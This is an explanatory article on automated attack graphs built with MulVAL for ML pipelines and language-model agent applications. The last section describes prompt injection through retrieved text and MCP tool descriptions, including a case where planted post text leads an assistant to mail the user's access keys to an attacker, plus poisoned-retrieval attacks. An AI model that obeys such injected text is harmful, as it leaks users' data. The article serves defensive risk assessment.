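# Automated attack graphs for assessing risk in machine-learning systems

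## What an attack graph shows about a machine-learning system

An attack graph is a directed graph of the ways an attacker can combine weaknesses and access to reach a goal. The idea comes from network security. A determined intruder who breaks into one machine usually goes on to attack others, so the danger of a flaw depends on what the affected machine can reach, which a list of flaws doesn't show. Machine-learning systems run on ordinary networks and face the same problem. They also have a weakness of their own, because an attacker can change a model's behaviour without changing its code, by altering the data it learns from or choosing the text it reads.

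Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. A company hosts its public website on a server running a flawed version of Apache, a common web-server program, and the flaw lets a remote attacker run code on that machine. The company keeps a feature store, a database of prepared values from which it trains a model, behind a second firewall. The store has an SQL injection flaw, which lets a caller change the stored data by slipping database commands into a request. The firewall lets the web server reach the store, and every hour a training server builds a new model from the store's contents and puts it into service. An attacker who takes over the web server can therefore rewrite the training data and wait for the company to deploy the resulting model. Neither flaw seems to threaten the model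 when considered separately, because the web server holds only a website and the firewall blocks access to the store from the internet.

Bitton and colleagues made this environment vulnerable on purpose, and it does not reproduce a real breach. For simplicity, they also left out the live trial of a new model against the old one, which a typical production system includes. Such a trial might catch a crude attack.

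### Pipelines, prediction services and agents

A training pipeline is a series of jobs that pull raw data from an organisation's storage, check and prepare it, then train and evaluate a model. A researcher may run these jobs by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset. In production, they run automatically on a cluster of machines, use live data and retrain the model often because the patterns in the data shift. A prediction service is a program that accepts inputs over a network and returns the model's outputs.

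An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as search, email or code execution. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) covers applications in which several agents each have their own task and one agent's output becomes another's input.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, as when a malware detector passes a malicious file. Some methods need access to the model's internals, while others need only its answers to repeated queries. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Model extraction means stealing the model file or querying the prediction service until the attacker can build a substitute that behaves much like the original. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model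 follows them instead of its user's or developer's. For example, an agent that handles incoming mail reads text from any stranger who writes to it.

All these attacks require some form of access. Poisoning needs write access to the training data, and evasion needs at least a way to submit inputs. Ordinary network weaknesses can give an attacker that access, so it makes sense to analyse them together with the machine-learning attacks.

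### What scanners and robustness tests leave out

Organisations already have tools for each half of the problem. A vulnerability scanner such as Nessus checks hosts for known software flaws. On the example network, it could at best produce a report with two entries on two machines. The report would not show that the database on one of them holds a model's training set. Bitton and colleagues point out that tampering with training data has very different consequences from tampering with an arbitrary file, because the damage spreads beyond the host that stores the data and into the model's decisions.

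Robustness libraries, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans and Foolbox, cover the other half. A tester loads a model, runs published attack algorithms against it and measures how well they succeed. These tests assess the model in isolation from any deployment. A model may do badly against an attack that needs its internal gradients but face little real risk from it if no outsider can obtain the model file. Attackers may still compromise a model that resists crafted inputs if its training data sits behind a badly patched web server. Bitton and colleagues note that the libraries omit where the model runs, what access and knowledge an attack requires, and what harm follows.

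An attack graph takes a scanner's findings as input, and a robustness test helps determine whether a particular step in the graph would work, so the graph does not replace either tool.

### Facts, rules, AND nodes and OR nodes

The graphs in this line of work are mostly logical attack graphs, whose nodes are facts, interaction rules and derived conclusions. A fact is a statement about the system given to the tool as input, for example that the feature store holds the training data. An interaction rule says that if certain conditions hold, the attacker gains a stated capability, and those conditions are the rule's preconditions. MulVAL, the open-source tool on which both Bitton and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues built, takes facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. A simplified rule for breaking into a network service looks like this:

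```
canRunCode(Attacker, Host) :-
    runsService(Host, Program, Port),
    hasRemoteFlaw(Host, Program),
    canReach(Attacker, Host, Port).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables, so the rule applies to any host and any program. A fact is a line with no conditions, such as `hasRemoteFlaw(webServer, apache).` When the facts satisfy every precondition, the tool adds the conclusion as a derived fact. That fact can satisfy a precondition of another rule, which is how the tool links separate flaws into a path.

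Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) designed MulVAL for system administrators who had to read a stream of bug reports and work out which ones mattered on their own network. Its rules describe general methods, such as exploiting a network service, while scanners and vulnerability databases supply the details of each flaw as facts, so a newly published flaw seldom requires a new rule. The original rules did not cover flaws that only leak or alter data, because the database they relied on did not record precisely which data such a flaw exposed. This gap matters for machine-learning systems because an injection flaw in a feature store is one of the flaws left out.

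A stripped-down graph of the example needs six nodes. (A working encoding would split nodes 1 and 4 into several facts each.)

| Node | Kind | Label | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive fact | The web server, open to the internet, has a remotely exploitable flaw | 2 |
| 2 | Rule | Remote exploit of a network service | 3 |
| 3 | Derived fact | The attacker can run code on the web server | 5 |
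| 4 | Primitive fact | The feature store accepts connections from the web server, has an injection flaw and holds the training data | 5 |
| 5 | Rule | SQL injection from a machine the attacker controls | 6 |
| 6 | Derived fact and goal | The attacker can write to the training data | none |

Node 5, like every rule node, is an AND node, so the attacker needs both node 3 and node 4. Derived facts are OR nodes, because any one rule that leads to them is enough. In the table, each derived fact has only one rule leading to it, but in the graph that Bitton and colleagues generated, two rules lead to the goal, which is a wrong output on an input of the attacker's choice. One is poisoning, by the route in the table. The other is evasion. Because the prediction service is open to the internet, an attacker who poses as a client can query the model and craft an input that fools it. Patching the web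 server would close the poisoning route but not the evasion route.

Formally, a logical attack graph is a tuple of six parts:

`AG = (Nr, Np, Nd, E, L, G)`

`Nr` is the set of rule nodes, which the papers call derivation nodes. `Np` is the set of primitive facts, those that come from the input, and `Nd` the set of derived facts. `L` gives every node its label, and `G`, a member of `Nd`, is the attacker's goal. The edges `E` obey a restriction:

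`E ⊆ ((Np ∪ Nd) × Nr) ∪ (Nr × Nd)`

Every arrow runs either from a fact to a rule that uses it or from a rule to the fact it yields. In the six-node graph, `Nr` = {2, 5}, `Np` = {1, 4}, `Nd` = {3, 6} and `G` = 6.

The definition goes back to *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006), which also specifies what a rule node means. For each rule node, the statement "if all the facts it uses are true, the fact it yields is true" must be an instance of the interaction rule on its label, with actual names in place of the variables. Ou, Boyer and McQueen draw arrows from the goal back to its causes because they read an edge as "depends on". Bitton and colleagues reversed the arrows, so figures from the two papers read in opposite directions, although the logic is the same.

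Under this definition, a fact either holds or does not. Ou and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had found no situation in network security where this caused trouble, because attacks almost always trace back to some misconfiguration. Machine-learning models are harder to describe this way, because an evasion attack typically succeeds on some share of attempts. Bitton and colleagues record as a yes-or-no fact that the model has an evasion weakness, then add the degree as a score.

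A path may also be missing from an attack graph only because nobody has written a rule for it. In *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) noted that MulVAL's default rules covered flaws in software but not in network protocols, so the tool could not represent several common network attacks.

### Attack trees and graphs of whole system states

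Attack trees, popularised by the security engineer Bruce Schneier, are an older model related to attack graphs. The attacker's goal is at the root, and each node splits into sub-goals, either all of them necessary (AND) or any one sufficient (OR), down to basic actions at the leaves. Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) contrast the two models in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*. A tree has a single goal and no cycles, while a graph may have several goals and may contain cycles. Trees also tend to show the attacker's exploits but leave the preconditions implicit, while graphs show both.

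For logical attack graphs the line is thinner than that. Ou, Boyer and McQueen regarded theirs as a special case of Schneier's trees, with cross-links between the branches. In their own worked example, an intruder who controls a web server can tamper with a file server in two ways, through a software flaw or through a careless file-sharing setting. A strict tree repeats the capture of the web server under both branches, while the graph holds it once and links both branches to it. The practical difference lies more in where the picture comes from. An analyst usually draws a tree by thinking backwards from a goal, and a tool computes a logical attack graph from facts about one particular system. (Search trees over jailbreak prompts, in which a program tries one rewording after another until a model drops its refusal, are a different thing: their nodes are prompts, not facts about a system.)

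Logical attack graphs differ more sharply from state graphs, in which each node is a snapshot of the entire system, recording every privilege the attacker holds, every connection and every setting at one moment. An edge is an attack step that changes one snapshot into another. Formally, a state graph consists of a set of states, a transition relation between them, the initial states and the success states. Ou, Boyer and McQueen write that a state graph shows "how the attack can happen", while a logical attack graph shows "why the attack can happen".

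State graphs grow fast because each combination of conditions can be a separate node. Suppose an attacker can exploit ten independent flaws in any order. Each flaw is either exploited or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the graph contains a separate path for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders. A logical attack graph of the same situation has ten derived facts, one for each flaw's effect.

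State graphs grow quickly in practice. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues published an early state-graph tool in 2002, in a paper reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Their small test network was described by 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ possible states, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the tool finished in about five seconds. When they added two hosts, four types of attack and some further vulnerabilities and firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours. The search itself took only five minutes of that, so unpolished graph-building code explains much of the running time, but it doesn't explain the size of the graph. When Ou, Boyer and McQueen ran the same tool on ten hosts with five flaws each, they got a graph of 10 million edges. Their own logical attack graphs grow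 at most with the square of the number of hosts.

The saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that a successful exploit never destroys the precondition of another, so the attacker never has to backtrack. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) made this assumption explicit. If attackers never lose what they have gained, the order of the steps doesn't matter and the tool doesn't need to store it. The assumption is mostly harmless for network intrusions. It fits somewhat less well when a pipeline retrains every hour, because an attacker who loses write access to the feature store may also lose the poisoned model once clean data replaces the altered records. A logical attack graph shows that an attacker can reach a given state, but not how long the attacker can maintain it.

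### From hand-drawn graphs to agents

Before these tools existed, red teams, which attack an organisation's systems to test them, drew attack graphs by hand. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, called the results "gigantic", and Sheyner and colleagues judged the method impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. By 1998 Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler had built a program to generate attack graphs, but it searched forward from the attacker's starting point and so explored flaws that did not help the attacker reach the goal. In 2002 Sheyner and colleagues turned to model checking, which tests a formal description of a system against a requirement and returns a counterexample if the requirement fails. They modified a model checker to return every counterexample, and together these formed the attack graph. MulVAL followed in 2005. On a real network with hundreds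 of users, it found a breach of the access policy that software flaws had made possible, and the administrators acted on it. The move from printing separate attack paths to generating complete logical attack graphs came a year later. Other groups then wrote rules for cloud systems and connected devices. According to Bitton and colleagues, nobody had covered machine learning before their 2021 extension, which introduced facts for models, training data and the jobs that link them. In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues did the same for applications built from agents. As late as 2023, Konsta and colleagues wrote that security experts still produced attack graphs by hand.

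## Modelling a machine-learning pipeline and deriving its attack paths

*Mulval Attack Graphs*, the instructions for a packaged copy of MulVAL, explains how users can load their own rule files. Bitton and colleagues added machine learning to MulVAL in this way. They released the work as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023.

With the new rules in place, an analyst has to describe the pipeline and the network around it, and specify what the attacker starts with and the goal. The tool then derives the attack paths from this description. Writing the description takes most of the work and is where most mistakes can occur.

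### Assets, attackers and techniques

Bitton and colleagues based their list of 15 assets on two production platforms, Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended. Seven of the assets store or prepare data: the data lake (which holds raw data), the feature store, and the jobs that extract, validate, prepare and label the data and select the features. Three concern the model itself: the training job, the trained model file and the repository that keeps its versions. Another three check a new model before it fully replaces the old one, and the last two put the model into service and monitor its performance.

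The attacker model separates access from knowledge. Of its 11 kinds of access, seven are to the pipeline or its contents: the pipeline as a whole, the model file, its predictions, and the raw, training, labelled and validation data. Two cover queries to the prediction service. A score-based query returns the model's confidence in each possible answer, while a decision-based query returns only the answer. The last two are access to surrogate data, which resembles the training data, and to whatever a sensor measures, such as an object in front of a camera. Both are largely outside the organisation's control.

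The extension defines eight kinds of attacker knowledge (the preprint's numbering reaches nine because it skips a number). They range from complete knowledge of the pipeline to a general idea of the model's task. Of the six in between, three concern the model (the exact model, its training settings or only its algorithm) and three concern the data (the training set, the raw data or only its statistical properties). Knowledge needs its own category because an attacker can have it without accessing the organisation's machines. For example, an attacker knows the model exactly if the company uses one that anyone can download, and the extension has a rule for that case.

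The 21 attack techniques comprise five evasion attacks, eight poisoning attacks and eight attacks on confidentiality. One evasion attack uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's error. Two estimate the gradients by querying the model and observing either its scores or only its decisions. The other two rely on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker trains a substitute model, crafts inputs that fool it and sends them to the real one.

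The poisoning attacks cover every combination of three choices. The attacker either knows the pipeline completely or works through a substitute model, wants either particular wrong answers or a generally useless model, and targets either the training job or the earlier feature selection. The confidentiality attacks determine whether a given record was in the training data, infer general properties of that data, reconstruct records, or copy the model. In one of them, the attacker breaks in and takes the files.

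### Writing the pipeline as facts

Bitton and colleagues end most predicate names with a digit for the number of arguments. Without the digits, three facts about an invented fraud-detection pipeline look like this:

```
model(fraud, treeLearner, model1, modelRepository, table1, featureStore).
trainingData(fraud, model1, table1, featureStore).
dataTransformationJob(job7, worker3, rawLog, dataLake, table1, featureStore).
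```

According to the `model` fact, the algorithm `treeLearner` produced `model1` from the training data in `table1`. The model file is on the host `modelRepository`, and the table is on the host `featureStore`. The `trainingData` fact also links `table1` to `model1`. According to the `dataTransformationJob` fact, `job7` runs on `worker3`, reads a raw log from the data lake and writes `table1` to the feature store.

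The job needs six arguments because an attacker could interfere in several places. An attacker who can alter the raw log changes the training table the next time the job runs, and one who controls `worker3` can change how the job processes the data.

Production jobs usually run on a cluster. Data and jobs enter through a gateway, a master assigns the work, and worker machines carry it out. The analyst records each worker's gateway and master, and two rules then copy any raw data and transformation jobs at the gateway to every worker. These rules save a lot of typing, but they may overstate what an attacker gains. In the graph, an attacker who captures one worker reaches the whole dataset, although a real worker often holds only part of it.

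Other facts specify which program monitors the model's performance and which host can start retraining or collect new data. These matter for the timing of an attack, since an attacker who has altered the training data gains nothing until the pipeline trains on it.

### From a file to a model

Ordinary network rules can establish that an attacker can read a file. The following rule, with its names lightly shortened, turns that into access to a model:

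```
modelAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, read) :-
    malicious(Principal),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost, TrainingData, DataHost),
    accessFile(Principal, ModelHost, read, Model).
```

The predicate `accessFile` comes from MulVAL's network vocabulary. Stan and colleagues describe it as meaning that a principal, which is any user or attacker who can act in the system, can read, write or execute the files at a given path on a given host. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the model repository and the network rules derive `accessFile(attacker, modelRepository, read, model1)`. The host and file match those in the `model` fact, so the tool derives that the attacker has read access to the fraud model. Another rule gives anyone with access to the model file full knowledge of the model, which some of the stronger evasion attacks require.

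Query access has a similar rule. It requires that a prediction service offers the model on a port, that the attacker can reach that port over the network, and that the host's access controls accept the connection. These two rules connect the network part of the graph to the machine-learning part. Everything before them in the graph could come from a conventional MulVAL analysis.

### An evasion rule and a poisoning rule

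Each attack technique becomes a rule whose conclusion is a threat. The rule for decision-based evasion has five preconditions:

```
evasionAttack(Principal, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(Principal),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost,
          TrainingData, Labels, ValidationData),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost, evasionVulnerability),
    queryAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, decision, full),
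    taskKnowledge(Principal, Pipeline, Model, AnyLevel).
```

An attacker can make the model give a wrong output if the model has an evasion weakness and the attacker has full query access, sees the model's decisions, and has some knowledge of the task. Full query access is necessary because a single decision contains very little information, so the attacker needs many of them. HopSkipJump, the example Bitton and colleagues give, submits many slightly different inputs and observes where the model's decision flips. It uses these flips to estimate which direction of change will move an input across the decision boundary.

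The rule for transfer-based poisoning has ten preconditions:

```
evasionAttack(Principal, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(Principal),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost,
          TrainingData, Labels, ValidationData),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost, transferabilityVulnerability),
    taskKnowledge(Principal, Pipeline, Model, full),
    surrogateDataAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, full),
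    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, ModelHost, poisoningVulnerability),
    trainingDataAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, TrainingData, write, limited),
    labeledDataAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, Labels, write, limited),
    modelRetrainedContinuously(Pipeline, Model),
    queryAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, decision, limited).
```

The targeted poisoning rule has the same conclusion as the evasion rule because both attacks make the model wrong on inputs the attacker chooses. Its preconditions roughly follow the order of the attack. The attacker first trains a substitute model on surrogate data and uses it to calculate which poisoned records would mislead the real model. The attacker then writes those records and their labels into the training set. Limited write access is enough because the attack changes only a few records. Next, the pipeline has to retrain. Finally, the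 attacker submits the input that the poisoned model will misjudge, which takes only a few queries.

Three of the 15 assets check a new model before release and another validates incoming data, but the poisoning rule has no precondition that refers to any of these four. A pipeline that rejects suspicious data therefore has the same attack path as one that trains on all the data it receives, and only the severity score differs.

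Datalog compares constants literally, so a fact that grants `full` query access does not satisfy a precondition that requires `limited` access. The modeller has to add a rule that `full` access includes `limited` access. Stan and colleagues specified this kind of ordering for network traffic, where the ability to alter a data flow includes the ability to read it.

### Deriving both paths in the demonstration network

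The demonstration uses the company network from the earlier example. Its outer firewall allows traffic from the internet to the web server and the prediction service. The inner firewall protects the feature store, the training server and the model repository, and allows only connections from the web server and the prediction service to the feature store.

To keep the graph readable, Bitton and colleagues chose a single threat, evasion, and loaded only the two techniques just described. This is partly why the graph has two main paths. The same network is open to other attacks on the list, such as copying the model through queries, which requires little more than the query access any client has.

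The evasion path has three steps:

| Step | What the tool combines | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall admits traffic to the prediction service | The attacker can connect to the prediction service |
| 2 | Step 1, and the service returns the model's decisions to its clients | The attacker has decision-based query access |
| 3 | Step 2, the model has an evasion weakness, and the attacker knows the task | The attacker can craft an input that the model gets wrong |

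No software flaw appears anywhere in this path.

The poisoning path has five steps:

| Step | What the tool combines | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall admits web traffic to the web server | The attacker can connect to the web server |
| 2 | Step 1, and the web server runs a flawed version of Apache | The attacker can run code on the web server |
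| 3 | Step 2, and the inner firewall lets the web server connect to the feature store | The attacker can connect to the feature store |
| 4 | Step 3, the store has an SQL injection flaw, and it holds the training data | The attacker can write to the training data |
| 5 | Step 4, hourly retraining, and the other preconditions of the poisoning rule | The attacker can make the new model wrong on a chosen input |

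A network diagram shows few of the "other preconditions" in step 5. The attacker needs surrogate data and full knowledge of the task, both of which the analyst must assume. The attacker also needs write access to the labels. Bitton and colleagues say that the feature store holds features but do not say where the labels are, so anyone who rebuilds the example has to choose a location. If the labels are in a separate, well-protected database, the poisoning rule does not apply.

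The poisoning rule also requires query access, which comes from step 2 of the evasion path. The two paths share this node, so cutting off outsiders' access to the prediction service would block both. Requiring a connection to that service can be too strict for some systems. A fraudster, for example, can send an input to a fraud model by making a payment, without connecting to the prediction service. An analyst of such a system would have to enter query access directly as a fact, or the tool would miss the path.

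### How a wrong fact removes a path

In the preprint's description of the environment, the feature store listens on port 3036. The inner firewall, described a few lines later, permits connections to the store on port 3306, which is the usual port for a MySQL database. Presumably someone swapped two digits. Entered as facts in the vocabulary of Stan and colleagues, the two statements would be:

```
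networkService(featureStore, sqlServer, tcp, 3036, dbUser).
aclNW(webServer, featureStore, tcp, 3306).
```

The `aclNW` fact records what a network firewall allows. From it, the tool would derive that an attacker who controls the web server can reach the feature store on port 3306. To exploit the injection flaw, the attacker must reach the port on which the vulnerable service listens, so the rule uses one variable for both ports. Because the service is listed on port 3036 instead of 3306, the rule cannot apply, and steps 4 and 5 of the poisoning path both fail.

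MulVAL builds its graph by tracing how it proved the attacker's goal. Steps 1 to 3 of the poisoning path would still be true, but they would no longer contribute to any proof of that goal, so they would disappear from the graph too. The graph would still show the evasion path, but nothing would warn the analyst that the poisoning path was missing.

The prediction service has the same problem. Its description places it on port 80, the outer firewall admits traffic to it on port 8080, and the account of the evasion path mentions port 3036. This mismatch would remove the evasion path, and also the poisoning path, because the poisoning rule requires query access too. MulVAL would then produce an empty graph, as it does for a network that an attacker cannot enter. Both paths appear in the graph that Bitton and colleagues generated, so the ports in their input file presumably agreed, and the errors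 probably affect only the text.

Any fact that must match another can fail in this way. The rule for model access requires the model's identifier to match its file path. If the scanner records a full path and the person describing the pipeline types a short name, the attacker in the attack graph can read the file but never gains access to the model. Bitton and colleagues' listings contain similar errors. For example, the `model` fact has six arguments in one listing and seven in another, and Datalog treats these as unrelated predicates.

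Errors in rules can also add false attack paths. Unlike a misspelled constant, which matches nothing, a misspelled variable becomes a new variable that can match anything. The printed poisoning rule spells the variable for the labels one way where it describes the model and another way where the attacker writes to them. As printed, the rule would let an attacker poison the model with write access to any labels recorded for it, even if the pipeline no longer trains on them. The version above corrects the spelling.

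An analyst can catch some of these mistakes with simple checks, such as listing every firewall permission that leads to a port where no service listens, or adding a weakness that should obviously open a path and seeing whether the path appears. It would help more if the tool could explain why a conclusion is missing. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2008 extension by Saha that comes close to this by recording why a condition containing a "not" failed.

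### Where facts come from and how they go stale

Stan and colleagues built a program that collects facts automatically and connected a copy of it to each switch in a simulated power plant. The program scanned for some facts, using nmap to find hosts and services, OpenVAS to find known flaws, and the machines' own commands to list users and firewall rules. It took others from a prepared knowledge base, for example that SSH is a login service, and filled in default values where information was missing. A person entered the rest, including the attacker's location, the attacker's goal and which data was unencrypted. The scans covered only IP networks, so facts about the plant's Bluetooth and serial connections had to come from other sources.

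Other attack-graph tools rely on similar data. Konsta and colleagues list one that combines Nessus scans with data from Sidewinder and Check Point firewalls and public vulnerability databases. None of these sources records which table trains which model. Bitton and colleagues describe no tool for collecting such facts. Production pipelines are automated, however, so their configuration files must already name the jobs, inputs and outputs. A script could translate much of that information into facts, but an analyst would still have to judge what the attacker knows.

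| Kind of fact | Likely source | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts, services and ports | Network scan | A new machine or a moved service |
| Known software flaws | Vulnerability scan, public databases | A patch, or a newly published flaw |
| Permitted connections | Firewall configuration | A changed rule or a temporary exception |
| Jobs, tables and the models they feed | Pipeline configuration, or a person who knows it | A new data source, table or job |
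| The attacker's knowledge and surrogate data | The analyst's assumption | A published model or a leaked dataset |
| The model's weaknesses | Robustness test or the analyst's judgement | Retraining |

The default values that Stan and colleagues chose tend to keep attack paths in the graph. If a scan finds a service but not its port, the program enters the port as `unknown` and adds a firewall permission for an `unknown` port, so the two match. If the type of account a user has on a machine is unknown, the program enters it as an administrator's account. The graph may then contain attacks that would fail, but an analyst can investigate and discard these, and wouldn't know to investigate a path missing from the graph. A similar default for pipelines would be to treat any table in the feature store as possible training data for any model until someone shows otherwise.

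Defaults fill in missing facts but don't catch outdated ones, which look complete. Suppose a team moves its training data to a new table that the attacker can write to, but the `trainingData` fact still refers to the old table. The attack graph then omits the poisoning path, even though the real system is as exposed as before. Facts gathered on different days cause a related problem, because combining Monday's scan with Friday's firewall rules may describe a network that never existed.

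Retraining adds a difficulty that ordinary networks don't have. If each hourly version of the model in the demonstration has its own identifier, facts about it expire within the hour. If all versions share an identifier, the facts still match, but last month's robustness test was run on a model no longer in use. Stan and colleagues did not measure how often their facts were wrong or out of date, so it is hard to know how often an organisation should collect them again.

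Vulnerability scans cannot detect flaws that nobody has found yet. MulVAL partly compensates for this by letting an analyst enter a hypothetical bug in a program as a fact and see what an attacker could do with it, as Tayouri and colleagues explain. For example, an organisation could enter such a bug for its training server and check whether an outsider would then reach the model.

### Whether a model "has" an evasion weakness

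Both attack rules include a fact stating that the model has a certain weakness. For software, the corresponding fact is fairly clear. A copy of Apache either has a given flaw or does not, a scanner can usually detect it, and a patch removes it. Bitton and colleagues define a weakness in a model as an inherent ability to manipulate its input systematically, and they trace it to limitations of the learning algorithms. By that definition, almost every model has an evasion weakness to some degree. An organisation with ten models would enter the same fact for each one, so the fact would not distinguish between them.

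Leaving the fact out for models that do well in a robustness test creates a worse problem. Suppose an attack succeeds against one model on 3 inputs in 100 and against another on 90. If the analyst enters the fact for both, their paths look identical. If the analyst enters it only for the weaker model, the stronger model has no evasion path. A success rate of 3 per cent may be tolerable for a model that recommends products, but it is much less so for a malware detector, because an attacker can prepare a hundred variants of a malicious file and needs only one to pass.

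The fact has five arguments: the pipeline, the algorithm, the model, its host and the type of weakness. None records how much the attacker may alter an input, how many queries the attack uses or how often it succeeds. An analyst could set a threshold for the success rate and enter the fact only when a named attack exceeds it within the service's query limit. That would at least make the fact testable, but the threshold would not appear in the graph, and two analysts with different thresholds could draw different graphs of the same system.

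Transferability fits this format especially badly. Whether an input crafted on a substitute model fools the real one depends on both models, but the fact includes only the real one. The distinction between full and limited query access is similarly weak because the rules give no number for either. A service that allows each client a thousand queries a day might count as limited, but an attacker with fifty accounts could make fifty thousand.

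The most defensible convention is to enter the evasion fact for every model and use the score to represent how vulnerable each one is, as Bitton and colleagues do. Because every model then has the evasion fact, whether a path exists depends almost entirely on the access facts. The graph can still distinguish a model that anyone on the internet can query from one that only an internal job can reach, but it can't show which of two equally exposed models is easier to fool.

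### Coverage and use so far

In their survey, Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications up to 2021 that mentioned MulVAL, of which 38 extended it. Only one extension, by Bitton and colleagues, was for machine learning. It added 54 rules according to the survey's text and 53 according to its table. Tayouri and colleagues also compared MulVAL's rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The rules covered 42 of the catalogue's 205 techniques and none of those for reconnaissance or for controlling compromised machines remotely. They concluded that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment tool yet".

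That verdict is a little harsh, because the covered techniques make up only 20 per cent of the catalogue but account for 34 per cent of its recorded uses by attacker groups. Still, the gaps matter for machine learning. A poisoning path usually begins with an ordinary intrusion, and if the rule for that intrusion is missing, the graph omits the whole path. The catalogue did not include attacks on machine learning at the time, so the comparison could not show how complete the new rules were.

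Neither Bitton and colleagues nor Tayouri and colleagues describe running the extension on a live production system, whereas Ou and colleagues tried the original MulVAL on a real network. The evidence that the extension works comes from one small network with known weaknesses, in which the tool found the paths its rules were written to find. That demonstration does not show how many facts a large organisation would have to enter, how long that would take or how many of them would be wrong.

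The list of 21 techniques dates from 2021 and does not include prompt injection. The models it covers return predictions and cannot send mail or run code, so no rule describes how text that a model reads could lead to an action.

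## Modelling an application built from language-model agents

In a conventional pipeline, an attacker who wants to read a file or run a command usually has to break into a machine first. An application built from agents already contains programs that read files and run commands in response to text requests, so an attacker who controls some of that text may not have to break into anything.

### When text works as an instruction

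A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, any material the agent has looked up and the results of tool calls as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) notes that a string a tool copies from a file or a web page can become part of the next prompt and influence what the agent does.

Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and describes each one with a name, a short text in ordinary language and a list of inputs. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the model treats these descriptions as trusted, so a malicious one can steer its behaviour.

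Once the attacker's text has reached the model, the remaining steps of the attack can be carried out with tools the agent is permitted to use. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains planted instructions. The assistant follows them, using its tools for reading local files and sending mail to send the attacker a configuration file that contains access keys. The attacker needs only a place to publish text and an address to receive the file, and does not have to compromise the assistant, the model or any server.

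Zhao and colleagues then examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent), on 370 servers (27.2 per cent), could be used in such an attack. These figures do not measure the share of users at risk, because a leak requires a suitable combination of tools on one assistant. In their view, the underlying problem is that MCP neither stops retrieved text from influencing decisions about tools nor limits each tool to the access a task requires.

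*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "composition surface" for the exposure that appears only when servers, tools and agents work together. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, call the result "policy-level remote code execution". An attacker who steers the model's decisions gets much the same effect as one who runs code on the machine, even if the code has no flaw. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and an expert then reviewed it, so the list is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of how often such attacks happen.

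An attack graph of an agent application therefore has to show where text can go. The precondition for an attack is that the attacker's text reaches a model, whereas in the pipeline example it was a permitted connection to a port. What the attacker can do next depends on that model's tools and on which other agents read its output.

### ATAG's four modules

ATAG, the extension of MulVAL by Gandhi and colleagues, divides the work into four modules. The first, the Agent Modeler, turns a description of the application into facts:

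| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(A)` | Agent A receives the user's input |
| `outputAgent(A, Output)` | Agent A produces the final output, which is either text or an action |
| `execCode(A, Tool)` | Agent A can use this tool |
| `hacl(A, B, Type, Channel)` | Agent A communicates directly with agent B |
| `dataFlow(A, B, Type, Channel)` | Data from agent A reaches agent B indirectly, for example through shared storage |
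| `externalInteraction(Source, Destination, Service, Type)` | An agent exchanges data with an outside service |

The channel can be short-term memory, long-term memory that persists between runs, or a direct link from one agent's output to the next agent's input. Long-term memory would let an attacker plant text that takes effect days later, but neither case study uses it. They don't use `execCode` either. The rules represent an agent's tools only through `externalInteraction`, so they can't distinguish an agent that may only search a mailbox from one that may also delete its contents.

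The Vulnerability Mapper adds the weaknesses. For ordinary software, an analyst can look these up in the public CVE list, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, describes only broad categories of risk. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does not specify which model versions an attack works on. The researchers therefore built their own LLM vulnerability database. Each record has a unique combination of attack procedure, model version and technique. It also gives the type of tool involved, the tool's permissions, the effect, the severity and, if known, the attack success rate. In one recorded attack, the attacker adds a poisoned document to the collection a model searches. This attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

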